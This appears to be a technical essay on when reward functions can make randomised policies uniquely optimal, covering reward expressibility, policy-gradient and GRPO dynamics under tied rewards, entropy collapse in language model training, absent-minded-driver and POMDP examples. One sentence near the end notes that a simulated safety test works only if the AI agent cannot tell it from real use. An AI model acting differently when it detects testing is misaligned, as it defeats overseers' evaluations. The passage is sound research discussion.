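Ortner gives two examples to show why the assumptions matter. One shows that it isn't enough for the policies being combined to be equally good. The agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and in each state one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The two policies that take the rewarded action in only one state each have an average reward of 1/2, but combining them can give a policy that averages 1 or one that averages 0.

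The other example drops the unichain condition. In each of two states, the agent can stay and receive 1, or receive nothing and move to one of the two states at random. Staying in one state and moving in the other is optimal, because the agent soon ends up in the state where it stays. This gives two optimal policies, but combining them can produce a policy that moves in both states and earns nothing. The unichain condition prevents this by making every policy visit every state, so a policy that makes a mistake in any state can't be optimal.

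Ortner's theorem also covers a discounted problem whose start distribution gives every state a nonzero probability. The imaginary restarts turn it into an average-reward problem in which the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy.

Ortner concludes that "optimal actions are rather optimal in any context". This is right if the context consists of other optimal actions, but too strong otherwise. In the example with J = pq, suppose picking A at the start reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that will pick A again in the second state should still pick A at the start, because it earns 0.9. An agent that will pick B in the second state should stop at once.

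### Tasks without randomness that a reward cannot express

If two policies are optimal from every state, all their combinations are optimal too. A reward function therefore can't make only the acceptable policies optimal if some of their combinations are unacceptable, even if all the policies are deterministic. Skalse and Abate give the example of the task "always go in the same direction". On a grid where the state is the agent's position, the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal from every cell, then every move is optimal in every cell, and so are policies that change direction from cell to cell.

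The argument holds only if the agent can start anywhere. If it always starts from one cell in the middle of the grid, its position shows which way it set off. The designer can then make turning suboptimal by giving a reward of 0 for any move from the start and for continuing outwards in a straight line, and −1 for any other move. When the agent can start anywhere, the designer can get the same result by including the agent's first direction in the state.

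Abel and colleagues study this kind of limit in general, using lists of acceptable deterministic policies for an agent called Bob. Their main counterexample is the task of taking a different action in each of two states. Write AB for the policy that takes A in the first state and B in the second, so that the acceptable policies are AB and BA. If Bob alternates between the states whatever he does, his return is one amount from the first state plus another from the second. So

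J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB).

If AB and BA are both optimal, AA and BB must be optimal too. In the polytope, the midpoint between AB and BA is also the midpoint between AA and BB, so any face that contains the first pair also contains the second. Abel and colleagues report that this task is inexpressible whatever the discount factor or transition probabilities.

The same equation shows how the two standards differ. Suppose AA, AB and BA are acceptable and BB is not. If the three acceptable policies have equal returns, BB must have the same return too, so no reward function meets the strict standard. But if A gives more reward than B in both states, BB has a lower return than the other three. This meets the looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in return.

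Their algorithm either finds a reward that meets the strict standard or shows that none exists. It has four steps:

1. List the fringe, which consists of every unacceptable deterministic policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to earn the same, and every fringe policy to earn less by at least a margin ε.
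4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

The rewards need an upper and lower limit in the last step, because multiplying all of them by ten would also multiply the margin by ten.

Checking the fringe is enough because one can reach an optimal policy from any policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. A path from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable optimal one would have to pass through the fringe, where the return is lower, so some optimal policy must be acceptable. A path to that policy from any unacceptable policy also passes through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy earns no more than some fringe policy, which earns less than every acceptable one.

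Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They used small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose, but the results suggest that the counterexamples are not rare exceptions. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

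*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* says the two-state task fails because it violates one of the paper's axioms about preferences. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two possible futures can only scale the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. In the two-state task, B is the better second action after A, and A is the better second action after B, so at least one of these first steps reverses the preference.

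### Rewards with several components

Miura replaces the single reward with several and sets a minimum for the expected return from each. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum, and it doesn't have to maximise anything. This is enough for the two-state task. With a discount factor of 0.9 and alternating states, Bob's discounted count of B choices is 0 for AA, 10 for BB, about 4.7 for AB and about 5.3 for BA. Miura uses one reward to require a count of at least 2 and another to require at most 8, so AB and BA pass, while AA and BB fail.

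Miura's main theorem is that, for finite lists of good and bad policies, suitable rewards and minimums exist exactly when no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures. This condition always holds for deterministic policies if no bad policy has the same occupancy measure as a good one, because each bad policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope.

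The theorem also covers stochastic policies, since Miura's definitions allow them in both lists. Consider a single choice between A and B:

- If "always A" and "always B" are good and a fair coin is bad, no set of minimums works, because the coin lies halfway between the two good policies.
- If the coin is good and the other two are bad, two rewards are enough. One pays 1 for A, the other pays 1 for B, and each has a minimum of 1/2.

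The two minimums in the second case exclude every policy except the fair coin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this in general. It only separates the good policies from a finite list of bad ones, and a unique optimum has to be better than infinitely many alternatives.

Miura also considers a single reward with one minimum return. This can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures is also a weighted average of the bad ones'. The fair coin fails this test because its occupancy measure is an average of those of "always A" and "always B". Any reward that gives the coin a passing return therefore also gives a passing return to at least one of those two policies.

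## What reward training does when actions tie

When actions tie for best, every mixture of them is optimal, so the reward doesn't determine which mixture training produces. That depends on where the policy started, how the algorithm updates it, and chance.

### Value-based methods

A value-based method takes the action with the highest estimated value. If A and B both give a reward of exactly 1, its choice depends on errors in the estimates. Suppose both estimates start at 0, and each time the agent takes an action, it moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward. If it takes A first, A's estimate rises to 0.1 while B's stays at 0, so the agent chooses A from then on. If both estimates start at 2, each choice lowers the estimate of the chosen action, so the agent keeps switching between A and B. Noisy rewards can randomly change which estimate is higher. In all of these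 cases, one action has the higher estimate at almost every step, and nothing in the training pushes the agent towards choosing A 70% of the time.

A designer could turn the estimates into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate. Once the estimates are accurate, tied actions get equal probabilities, so a designer couldn't use this method to give one of two tied actions a 70% share. Thornley and colleagues rejected the softmax because they wanted the probability of bad moves to fall to zero, and a softmax leaves every action some probability. With values of 1 and 0, for example, the worse action still gets 27%.

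### Policy gradients with equal rewards

To see what REINFORCE does in the two-action example, it is easiest to follow the log-odds of choosing A, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even split and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. Suppose both actions pay r, and write α for the step size. After each choice REINFORCE makes the chosen action more likely:

- after A, z rises by αr(1 − p),
- after B, z falls by αrp.

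The agent chooses A with probability p, so the average step is

p · αr(1 − p) − (1 − p) · αrp = 0.

The variance of the step is

p · [αr(1 − p)]² + (1 − p) · [αrp]² = α²r²p(1 − p).

So the policy drifts at random, and the drift slows near certainty. With α = 0.1 and r = 1, each choice at an even split moves z by 0.05 and p by a little over 0.01. At p = 0.99, choosing A raises z by only 0.001, while choosing B lowers it by 0.099 but happens only once in a hundred choices. The typical change in p is about 125 times smaller than at an even split. A run that almost always chooses A can still drift back, but this may take a very long time.

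The random drift also changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) study a language model with random rewards and give a two-action example in which entropy falls on average if p is between 0.176 and 0.824 and rises otherwise. The same range applies to the REINFORCE calculation above, because for small steps the average change in entropy is negative exactly when 1 + (1 − 2p)z is positive. A policy that starts at an even split therefore tends to become less varied at first, even though the reward favours neither action.

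Most implementations subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce this kind of noise. If the baseline equals r, both steps are zero and the policy never moves. An agent that starts at p = 0.7 stays there, so the designer gets the intended mixture only if training started with it. A baseline can't remove the random drift if the rewards are noisy, because individual rewards still differ from their average. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) models a related update as a drift-diffusion process in which the scatter grows with the variance of the rewards.

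Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward, the baseline, from each answer's reward. In its usual form, it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, GRPO makes no update for that prompt.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) compares these updates when the reward for an answer is 1 if it agrees with the majority of the sampled answers. With three samples that all agree, REINFORCE makes the shared answer more likely, while GRPO makes no update. But the answers are not truly tied under this reward, because the more likely answer is in the majority more often. A group-mean baseline therefore slows the collapse but does not prevent it. If one of two possible answers has probability 0.6,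 its log-odds rise on average by 0.048 times the step size under REINFORCE and by 0.032 times with the baseline.

### Small differences and worse alternatives

When the rewards are unequal, the average step in z is

α p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

The average step is positive whenever A's reward is higher, however small the difference. If the policy followed the average exactly, starting from an even split with α = 0.1, it would reach p = 0.99 after about 1,080 choices when A's reward is 1 and B's is 0. If B's reward were 0.99, it would take about 108,000. Early in such a run, a small difference is hard to tell from a tie. Without a baseline, each step at an even split is about 0.05 up or down, 200 times the average step of 0.00025. But the average step and the variance both shrink in proportion to p(1 − p), so if the steps are small, the policy still settles on the better action in the long run.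 Thornley and colleagues trained some agents on coin values alone, which were unequal, and those agents likewise ended up pressing the button almost every time.

When two actions earn the same reward, the average training step may not be zero if a worse action is also available. Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer C with probability 0.2. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. On average, a policy gradient step changes an action's score by the step size α times the action's probability times its advantage. A's score therefore rises by 0.10α and B's by only 0.06α. A gains on B although they earn the same reward, because the model samples and reinforces A more often.

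In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the long-run behavior of GRPO by grouping a model's answers to a prompt into a few recurring ways of reasoning, treating each as an action, and following the average update. The correct answer with the highest starting probability ends up with all the probability, while the wrong answers become more evenly spread as their total probability shrinks. An exact tie for the highest starting probability would persist in these equations, but sampling a finite group adds random fluctuations, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. These fluctuations shrink as the group grows and vanish as the policy approaches certainty. The paper's training experiments, which use Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems, test how much checker error the training can tolerate, but they don't directly test which correct answer ends up with all the probability.

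How probability is split between tied actions also depends on the update rule. If an algorithm multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its advantage and then rescales, the probabilities of two correct answers grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Rad and colleagues derive this rule by penalising each step for moving far from the current policy. Standard convergence theorems may not determine the split. For example, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the total probability of the best actions goes to 1, which is consistent with any division among them.

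### Falling entropy in language models

Much of the evidence from language models comes from maths and programming problems, with a reward of 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Correct answers tie exactly with each other but score much higher than wrong ones.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless researchers intervene. They trained eleven open models from four families, using GRPO, REINFORCE and a third algorithm called PRIME, without a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains, as Cui and colleagues report. They fitted the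 relation

R = −a · e^H + b,

where R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants for each model. Constants estimated from the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. If the relation holds, performance can't rise above b − a, because entropy can't fall below zero.

Cui and colleagues argue that entropy falls when the answers a model already favours also tend to earn above-average rewards. In the two-action example, if the better action starts with a probability of 0.3, entropy rises until training brings that probability to one half, then falls. They found that the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage was mostly positive throughout training. On this account, differences in reward cause most of the fall in entropy, which can happen without ties among correct answers.

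Later papers examine which updates reduce entropy. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall to repeated training on tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) that occur in correct answers and already have a high predicted probability. Leaving these tokens out of training raised entropy in all three models tested. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall. It reports that models that lose more entropy are worse calibrated, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

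The relation Cui and colleagues found between entropy and performance may not hold for other training methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that entropy doesn't reliably indicate accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500. Preserving more entropy didn't consistently help either. Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' remedies, blocks updates to some of the tokens with the highest covariance. The documentation for verl, a training library, reports that their approach improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. But in the later comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov model's score on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew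 until they hit the length limit.

### Random rewards and clipping

Random rewards help separate these causes. If a fair coin decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, every answer has the same expected reward, so all answers tie. Chen and colleagues point out that Cui and colleagues' formula then predicts no change in entropy. But when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, entropy fell steadily under standard GRPO and rose when they removed clipping.

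Clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its value when the model produced the sample. With the usual setting of 0.2, an update stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 20% above the old value, and stops lowering it once it is more than 20% below. The upper limit can easily stop a rare token from becoming more common, but it can't affect a token whose probability was above 0.83, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. So even if rewards are pure noise, the upper limit tends to favour tokens that are already likely. The lower limit has the opposite effect because it keeps rare tokens from becoming rarer.

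In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove versions of both effects for simplified updates, assuming that one token has most of the probability. This assumption is reasonable for language models. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of positions at the start and 92% after 360 steps. With random rewards and the upper and lower limits both set to 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, and entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a model with freshly initialised weights, whose choices are close to uniform.

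To check the effect under a realistic optimiser, Park and colleagues copied a model partway through training and gave the copies the same update with different limits switched on. The upper limit lowered entropy by two to three times as much as the lower limit raised it. With only the lower limit on, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under genuine ones, which suggests that differences in reward also reduce entropy, even without the upper limit.

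Practitioners can control entropy by adjusting the clipping limits. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on Codeforces programming problems, and entropy fell steadily with an upper limit of 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.28 prevented the collapse and improved test accuracy. Removing clipping altogether is riskier. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping, a Llama model trained on random rewards improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 in 100 steps, but its accuracy then dropped sharply as the updates became too large.

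These experiments show that a model can lose variety when its rewards are tied, but they don't show that ties are the main cause of that loss in ordinary training. Ordinary training also has large differences in reward between right and wrong answers, and those differences also reduce variety.

### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often measure the loss of variety with pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@50 is over 99%. If, after training, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 50%, but its pass@50 falls to 50%.

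Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics problems, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

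*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this conclusion because pass@k credits a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong, and a model with many attempts may guess correctly. The paper counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that reinforcement learning helps at every value of k.

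Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to see whether correct answers were lucky guesses. On the hardest school maths problems that the models could solve, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME24 competition problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, and they don't show how often guessing affects the full results. Yue and colleagues also found the same reversal in programming, which is stronger evidence because a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Guessing may exaggerate the effect in mathematics, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

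Part of the loss may come from the algorithm. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the upper clipping limit and tested both versions on four sets of maths problems. Average pass@32 was 53.5% with the limit and 58.5% without it, while the average success rate per attempt was almost the same, at 38.0% and 38.2%. Results varied by 2 to 3 percentage points across the three runs of each version, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

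A fall in pass@k is not direct evidence of collapse among tied answers. A model that gives the same correct answer to a problem every time has a pass@k of 100% on that problem. Pass@k falls only if the model becomes less likely to find a correct answer to some problems, which can happen because training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. To find out whether a model has lost variety among correct answers, researchers have to compare those answers with each other.

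### Coin flips and random numbers

When a model is asked to flip a coin, "heads" and "tails" are both valid replies, so a checker that scores one reply at a time gives them the same reward. A model that says "heads" 85% of the time gets the full reward on every attempt, and training with an exact baseline leaves it at 85%.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found exactly this share of heads in 200 answers from one model. The bias was stronger for numbers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, the model gave 7 in 97% of cases, and from 1 to 100 it gave 42 in 78%. Telling it not to pick 42 shifted the bias to 37, which it gave in 52% of cases. Models from five other families were also biased toward particular numbers, though not always the same ones.

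How randomly a model chooses depends on the wording of the request and the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in English and Chinese, and found that several gave nearly even coin tosses in one language but collapsed onto one side in the other. When asked for random numbers from −10 to 10, most models favoured 3 and 7 or their negatives. On a task with a larger set of options, many models chose almost uniformly.

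If a program always picks the most likely token, a model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.51 outputs "heads" every time. *Heads or Tails* (2025) illustrates this effect with a biased simulated coin. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities avoids it, but can't correct wrong probabilities.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can state the right probabilities and still sample with a large bias. It proposes supplying a random draw from outside and asking the model whether to accept it. To produce a 1 with probability 0.3 from fair coin flips, for example, the model should accept every 0 and accept each 1 with probability 3/7. The model must still make some decisions at random, but the outside draw supplies part of the randomness.

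These tests measure finished models, so they don't show how much of the bias comes from reward training. Some of it may come from the text models learn from, since people also have favourite numbers and are poor at imitating coin flips. *Flipping Against All Odds* cites earlier work in which models reproduced such human biases and often exaggerated them. Testing the same model before and after reward training, with the same prompts and sampling settings, would show how much that training contributes.

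## Hidden information and limited memory

So far the agent has always seen the current state. If it can't tell some states apart and can't remember what it has already done, an ordinary Markovian reward can make a stochastic policy the unique optimum. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) give the standard example, a forgetful driver, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

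### The absent-minded driver

To get home, the driver has to leave the highway at the second exit, which gives a reward of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and gives a reward of 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel and gets a reward of 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. His policy is therefore a single number p, the probability of driving past an exit when he reaches it.

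He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected return is

J(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)².

The squared term is zero only at p = 2/3, so driving on with that probability is the unique optimum, with a return of 4/3. The deterministic policies, always leaving and always driving on, have returns of 0 and 1. Choosing by a fair coin flip has a return of 1.25, which is better than both.

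The reward is still Markovian. A driver who could see which exit he was at would pass the first and leave at the second, earning 4 every time.

A designer can use the same set-up to make any mixture the unique optimum. If the reward is 1 at the second exit and c at the motel, then J(p) = p − (1 − c)p². When c is below one half, J has its only maximum at p = 1/(2(1 − c)). For example, setting c to 2/7 makes it optimal to drive on 70% of the time. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) has an example with the same values as c = 0, where every deterministic policy gets a reward of 0 and choosing by a fair coin toss gets an expected reward of 1/4.

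### Why the earlier proof fails

The proof from advantages relies on changing the agent's policy in one state while keeping it fixed in all others. The driver can't do this, because any change to his policy at one exit also applies at the other.

Suppose the driver follows the optimal policy, p = 2/3. At the first exit, driving on has an advantage of 2/3 and leaving has one of −4/3. At the second exit, leaving has an advantage of 2 and driving on has one of −1. If he could tell the exits apart, the positive advantages would show that his policy was not optimal. But switching to always driving on would gain 2/3 at the first exit and lose 1 at the second, lowering his expected payoff by 1/3. Switching to always leaving would lower it by 4/3, because he would never reach the second exit, where leaving has a positive advantage.

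Expected return is still linear in the probabilities of the three possible trips, which are 1 − p for leaving at the first exit, p(1 − p) for leaving at the second, and p² for the motel. As p goes from 0 to 1, these probabilities trace a curve between the two deterministic policies. The set of distributions the driver can produce is this curve, which is not convex, and a linear function can have its only maximum partway along it.

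An initial mixture doesn't help him. If he tosses a coin before the trip to choose between always leaving and always driving on, he never gets home and earns at most 1. With a fresh toss at each exit, he may drive on at the first and leave at the second, which neither deterministic policy can do. In the earlier sections, some stationary policy always matched an initial mixture. Here the matching policy would leave at the first exit half of the time and never at the second, so the driver can't follow it without knowing where he is.

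Reward training also behaves differently here than with ties. The slope of J is 4 − 6p, so an average policy gradient step raises p when it is below 2/3 and lowers it when it is above. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in larger problems the expected return is a polynomial in many probabilities, and that finding its highest point is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient in every case. Gradient methods may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

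Piccione and Rubinstein used the driver to raise a puzzle about what he should believe when he reaches an exit. If he plans to drive on with probability 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so he should believe he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he now chooses a new probability p of driving on, for this exit and any later one, p = 1/3 maximizes his expected payoff under that belief. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 from the start. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), a reply, accepts that the considerations differ between planning and acting but denies that there is any inconsistency.

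The dispute doesn't change which plan is optimal, because J measures return from the start of the trip. Piccione and Rubinstein regard keeping to the original plan as the right rule. They also show that the puzzle disappears if the driver assumes he can change only his present choice and expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at any other exit. Leaving and driving on then both have an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

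### States that look alike

Reinforcement learning researchers model problems with hidden information as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states may give the same observation. A memoryless policy chooses an action based only on the current observation.

Armstrong's post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes a POMDP with two states, 1a and 1b, that look the same to the agent. Taking action A in 1a or B in 1b gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent in the same state. Taking B in 1a or A in 1b gives R and moves it to the other state. The agent is always in 1a after taking A and in 1b after taking B, so its last action determines the hidden state. It therefore earns R when it switches actions and loses R when it repeats one.

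An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn R every time after the first. One without memory, choosing A with probability p, switches with probability 2p(1 − p). After the first step, its average reward per step is

R · [2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)²] = −R(2p − 1)².

This is zero for a fair coin and negative for every other p. The fair coin is exactly optimal if the agent is equally likely to start in either state. If it always starts in 1a, B earns R on the first step, so the best probability of A is slightly lower, about 0.47 with a discount factor of 0.9.

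The example comes from Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, who use it to compare four kinds of policy. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are as follows:

- a deterministic memoryless policy earns at most −8,
- a fair coin earns 0,
- an agent that alternates earns at least 8, even if its first action is wrong,
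- an agent that sees the state earns 10.

Raising R widens all these gaps without limit, so the best stochastic memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one and still arbitrarily worse than what an agent with full information could achieve. Singh and colleagues also show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every observation at once, whereas an MDP always has one.

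Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe how partial observation changes the polytope of occupancy measures. The return stays linear in the occupancy measure, but only some points of the polytope remain available. In the two-state example, the agent must choose A equally often in both states, which requires

ρ(1a, A) · ρ(1b, B) = ρ(1b, A) · ρ(1a, B).

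This equation multiplies unknowns together, so its solutions in the polytope form a curved surface. That surface excludes the best corner, where the agent always switches, so a point that isn't a corner can be the only optimum.

The amount of randomness an agent needs depends on how many states can produce the same observation. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay report in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies* that if at most k states can produce an observation, some optimal memoryless policy mixes at most k actions when it receives that observation, and that some problems require all k. These need not be the actions that would be best in each of the k states. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has a third action that always gives a reward of R/2 and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that could see the state would never take this action, since switching states gives R. An agent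 that can't see the state and has no memory should take it every time, because mixing A and B gives an average reward of at most zero.

### When hidden information is not enough

When the state is hidden, randomizing can help only if the agent can face the same situation, as far as it can tell, more than once in a single run. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness and prove the result, which they credit to Isbell (1957). Without absentmindedness, the probability of any trajectory contains at most one action probability from each situation, so J is linear in each situation's action probabilities when those for the other situations are fixed. The agent can go through the situations one by one and replace each mixture with its best action without lowering its return. So if an optimal policy mixes, some deterministic policy does equally well, just as in an MDP.

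This also covers some forgetful agents. An agent that forgets its first move before making a second, different kind of choice still has a deterministic optimal plan, because it faces each choice only once. But if an agent can meet the same situation twice without remembering the first time, some reward functions make randomising strictly better. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 only for runs in which the agent takes one action on the first visit and another on the second.

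The agent's actions must also affect the hidden state. Montúfar and colleagues consider an agent that observes nothing and maximizes its long-run average reward. If every action, repeated forever, leads to the same long-run distribution over states, some deterministic policy is optimal. The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, because always choosing A keeps the agent in 1a and always choosing B keeps it in 1b.

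The forgetting can have causes other than a faulty memory. In Isbell's interpretation, the decision maker is an organisation whose members act at different times on the same simple instructions. Tewolde and colleagues give two reasons why designers may also want an AI system to forget. A safety test in simulation works only if the agent can't tell it from real use, so the agent must also forget earlier tests. And people may share medical details with a system only if it deletes those details afterwards.

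### What memory changes

An agent that remembers all its observations and actions again has a deterministic optimal policy. Its history determines the probability of each hidden state. Treating these probabilities as the state gives a new MDP whose state the agent can observe, so the result for full information applies.

*Randomness for Free* (2010) reaches the same conclusion by separating the agent's random choices from those of the environment. If the agent draws all its random numbers before it starts, each possible list of numbers turns the stochastic policy into a deterministic one. The stochastic policy's return is the average of the returns of these deterministic policies, so at least one of them must match or exceed it.

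For the driver, each list is a sequence of choices. With p = 2/3, he leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3, for a payoff of 0; leaves at the second with probability 2/9, for a payoff of 4; and drives past both with probability 4/9, for a payoff of 1. His average payoff is 4/3. To follow the best sequence every time, he would have to know whether he had already passed an exit. By choosing at random at each exit, he sometimes follows it without knowing where he is.

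Randomness is only a partial substitute for memory, as *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out. For example, a lock might open after ten correct presses of two buttons and give no sign of progress. A deterministic agent has to keep track of its place in the sequence. An agent that presses buttons at random needs no memory, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening the lock in any given ten presses. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) proves that memoryless randomisation is enough to reach a goal with positive probability whenever that is the aim. If the agent must reach the goal with probability 1, it may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if it can randomise.

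### Icard's argument

Philosophers and economists have often regarded randomising as pointless except to break ties. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2021) accepts this for an agent with unlimited resources, but gives two reasons for real agents to randomise. The simpler one is that an agent with no time to think further should take the option that looks best, and that option may involve chance. The other is that limited memory can make randomising strictly better, even for an agent that has worked out the best plan without any time or effort.

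Icard's main example, from work by Hellman and Cover, concerns a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both cases equally likely. An agent watches the tosses and keeps guessing which coin it is, but it has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. A better rule is to switch back to guessing 99% with probability 0.03 after each head, which is right about 77% of the time however long the agent watches.

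An agent with unlimited memory does no better by randomising as it goes than by following the best deterministic plan. Icard derives this from Kuhn's theorem, under which the agent can reproduce the same behaviour by drawing a deterministic plan at random at the start. The theorem fails if every plan has to fit in a fixed number of memory states. No deterministic two-state rule does much better than chance after 500 tosses, so choosing among these rules at random at the start cannot reach 77%.

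The gain from randomizing can be small. In another of Icard's examples, a motorist meets 35 stop signs. Skipping one carries a 10% chance of a fine of 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total. With memory, the best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three, at an expected cost of 27.1. For a motorist who can't count earlier stops, the expected cost is 28.1 for always stopping, 70 for always skipping, and 27.4 for skipping each sign with probability 0.1.

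The benefit of randomness also depends on the kind of memory limit. Icard notes that most complexity theorists expect randomness to add little when a computer's memory can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. His argument is about agents with fixed memory, however much data they receive.

Icard finds some support in an experiment by Machado (1993), who gave pigeons food for pecking two keys in varied orders. When the birds had to use both keys equally often, they learned to alternate. When they had to produce all pairs of pecks equally often, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. Balancing all triples requires a pattern of eight pecks, which no bird learned. Almost all produced sequences that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance. This fits the idea that animals randomise when a fixed pattern takes too much memory, but as Icard acknowledges, the eight-peck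 pattern is also hard to discover.

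## Rewarding several attempts together

A designer can also make a mixture optimal by scoring several separate attempts together, as long as the agent can't tell one attempt from another.

Suppose an agent makes n independent choices between A and B, with probability p of choosing A each time, and the designer pays f(k) when k of the choices are A. The expected reward is

J(p) = Σ_k C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) · f(k),

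where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n choices. This is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. When n is 1, it is the straight line from the two-action example. When n is 2 or more, it can curve, and its only maximum can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Two choices are enough to make any share q the unique optimum. Let the designer pay q if the choices differ, 2q − 1 if both are A, and nothing if both are B. Then

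J(p) = 2qp(1 − p) + (2q − 1)p² = q² − (p − q)²,

which is highest only at p = q. For a target of 70%, the payments are 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and an agent that chooses A 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average. Always choosing A earns 0.4.

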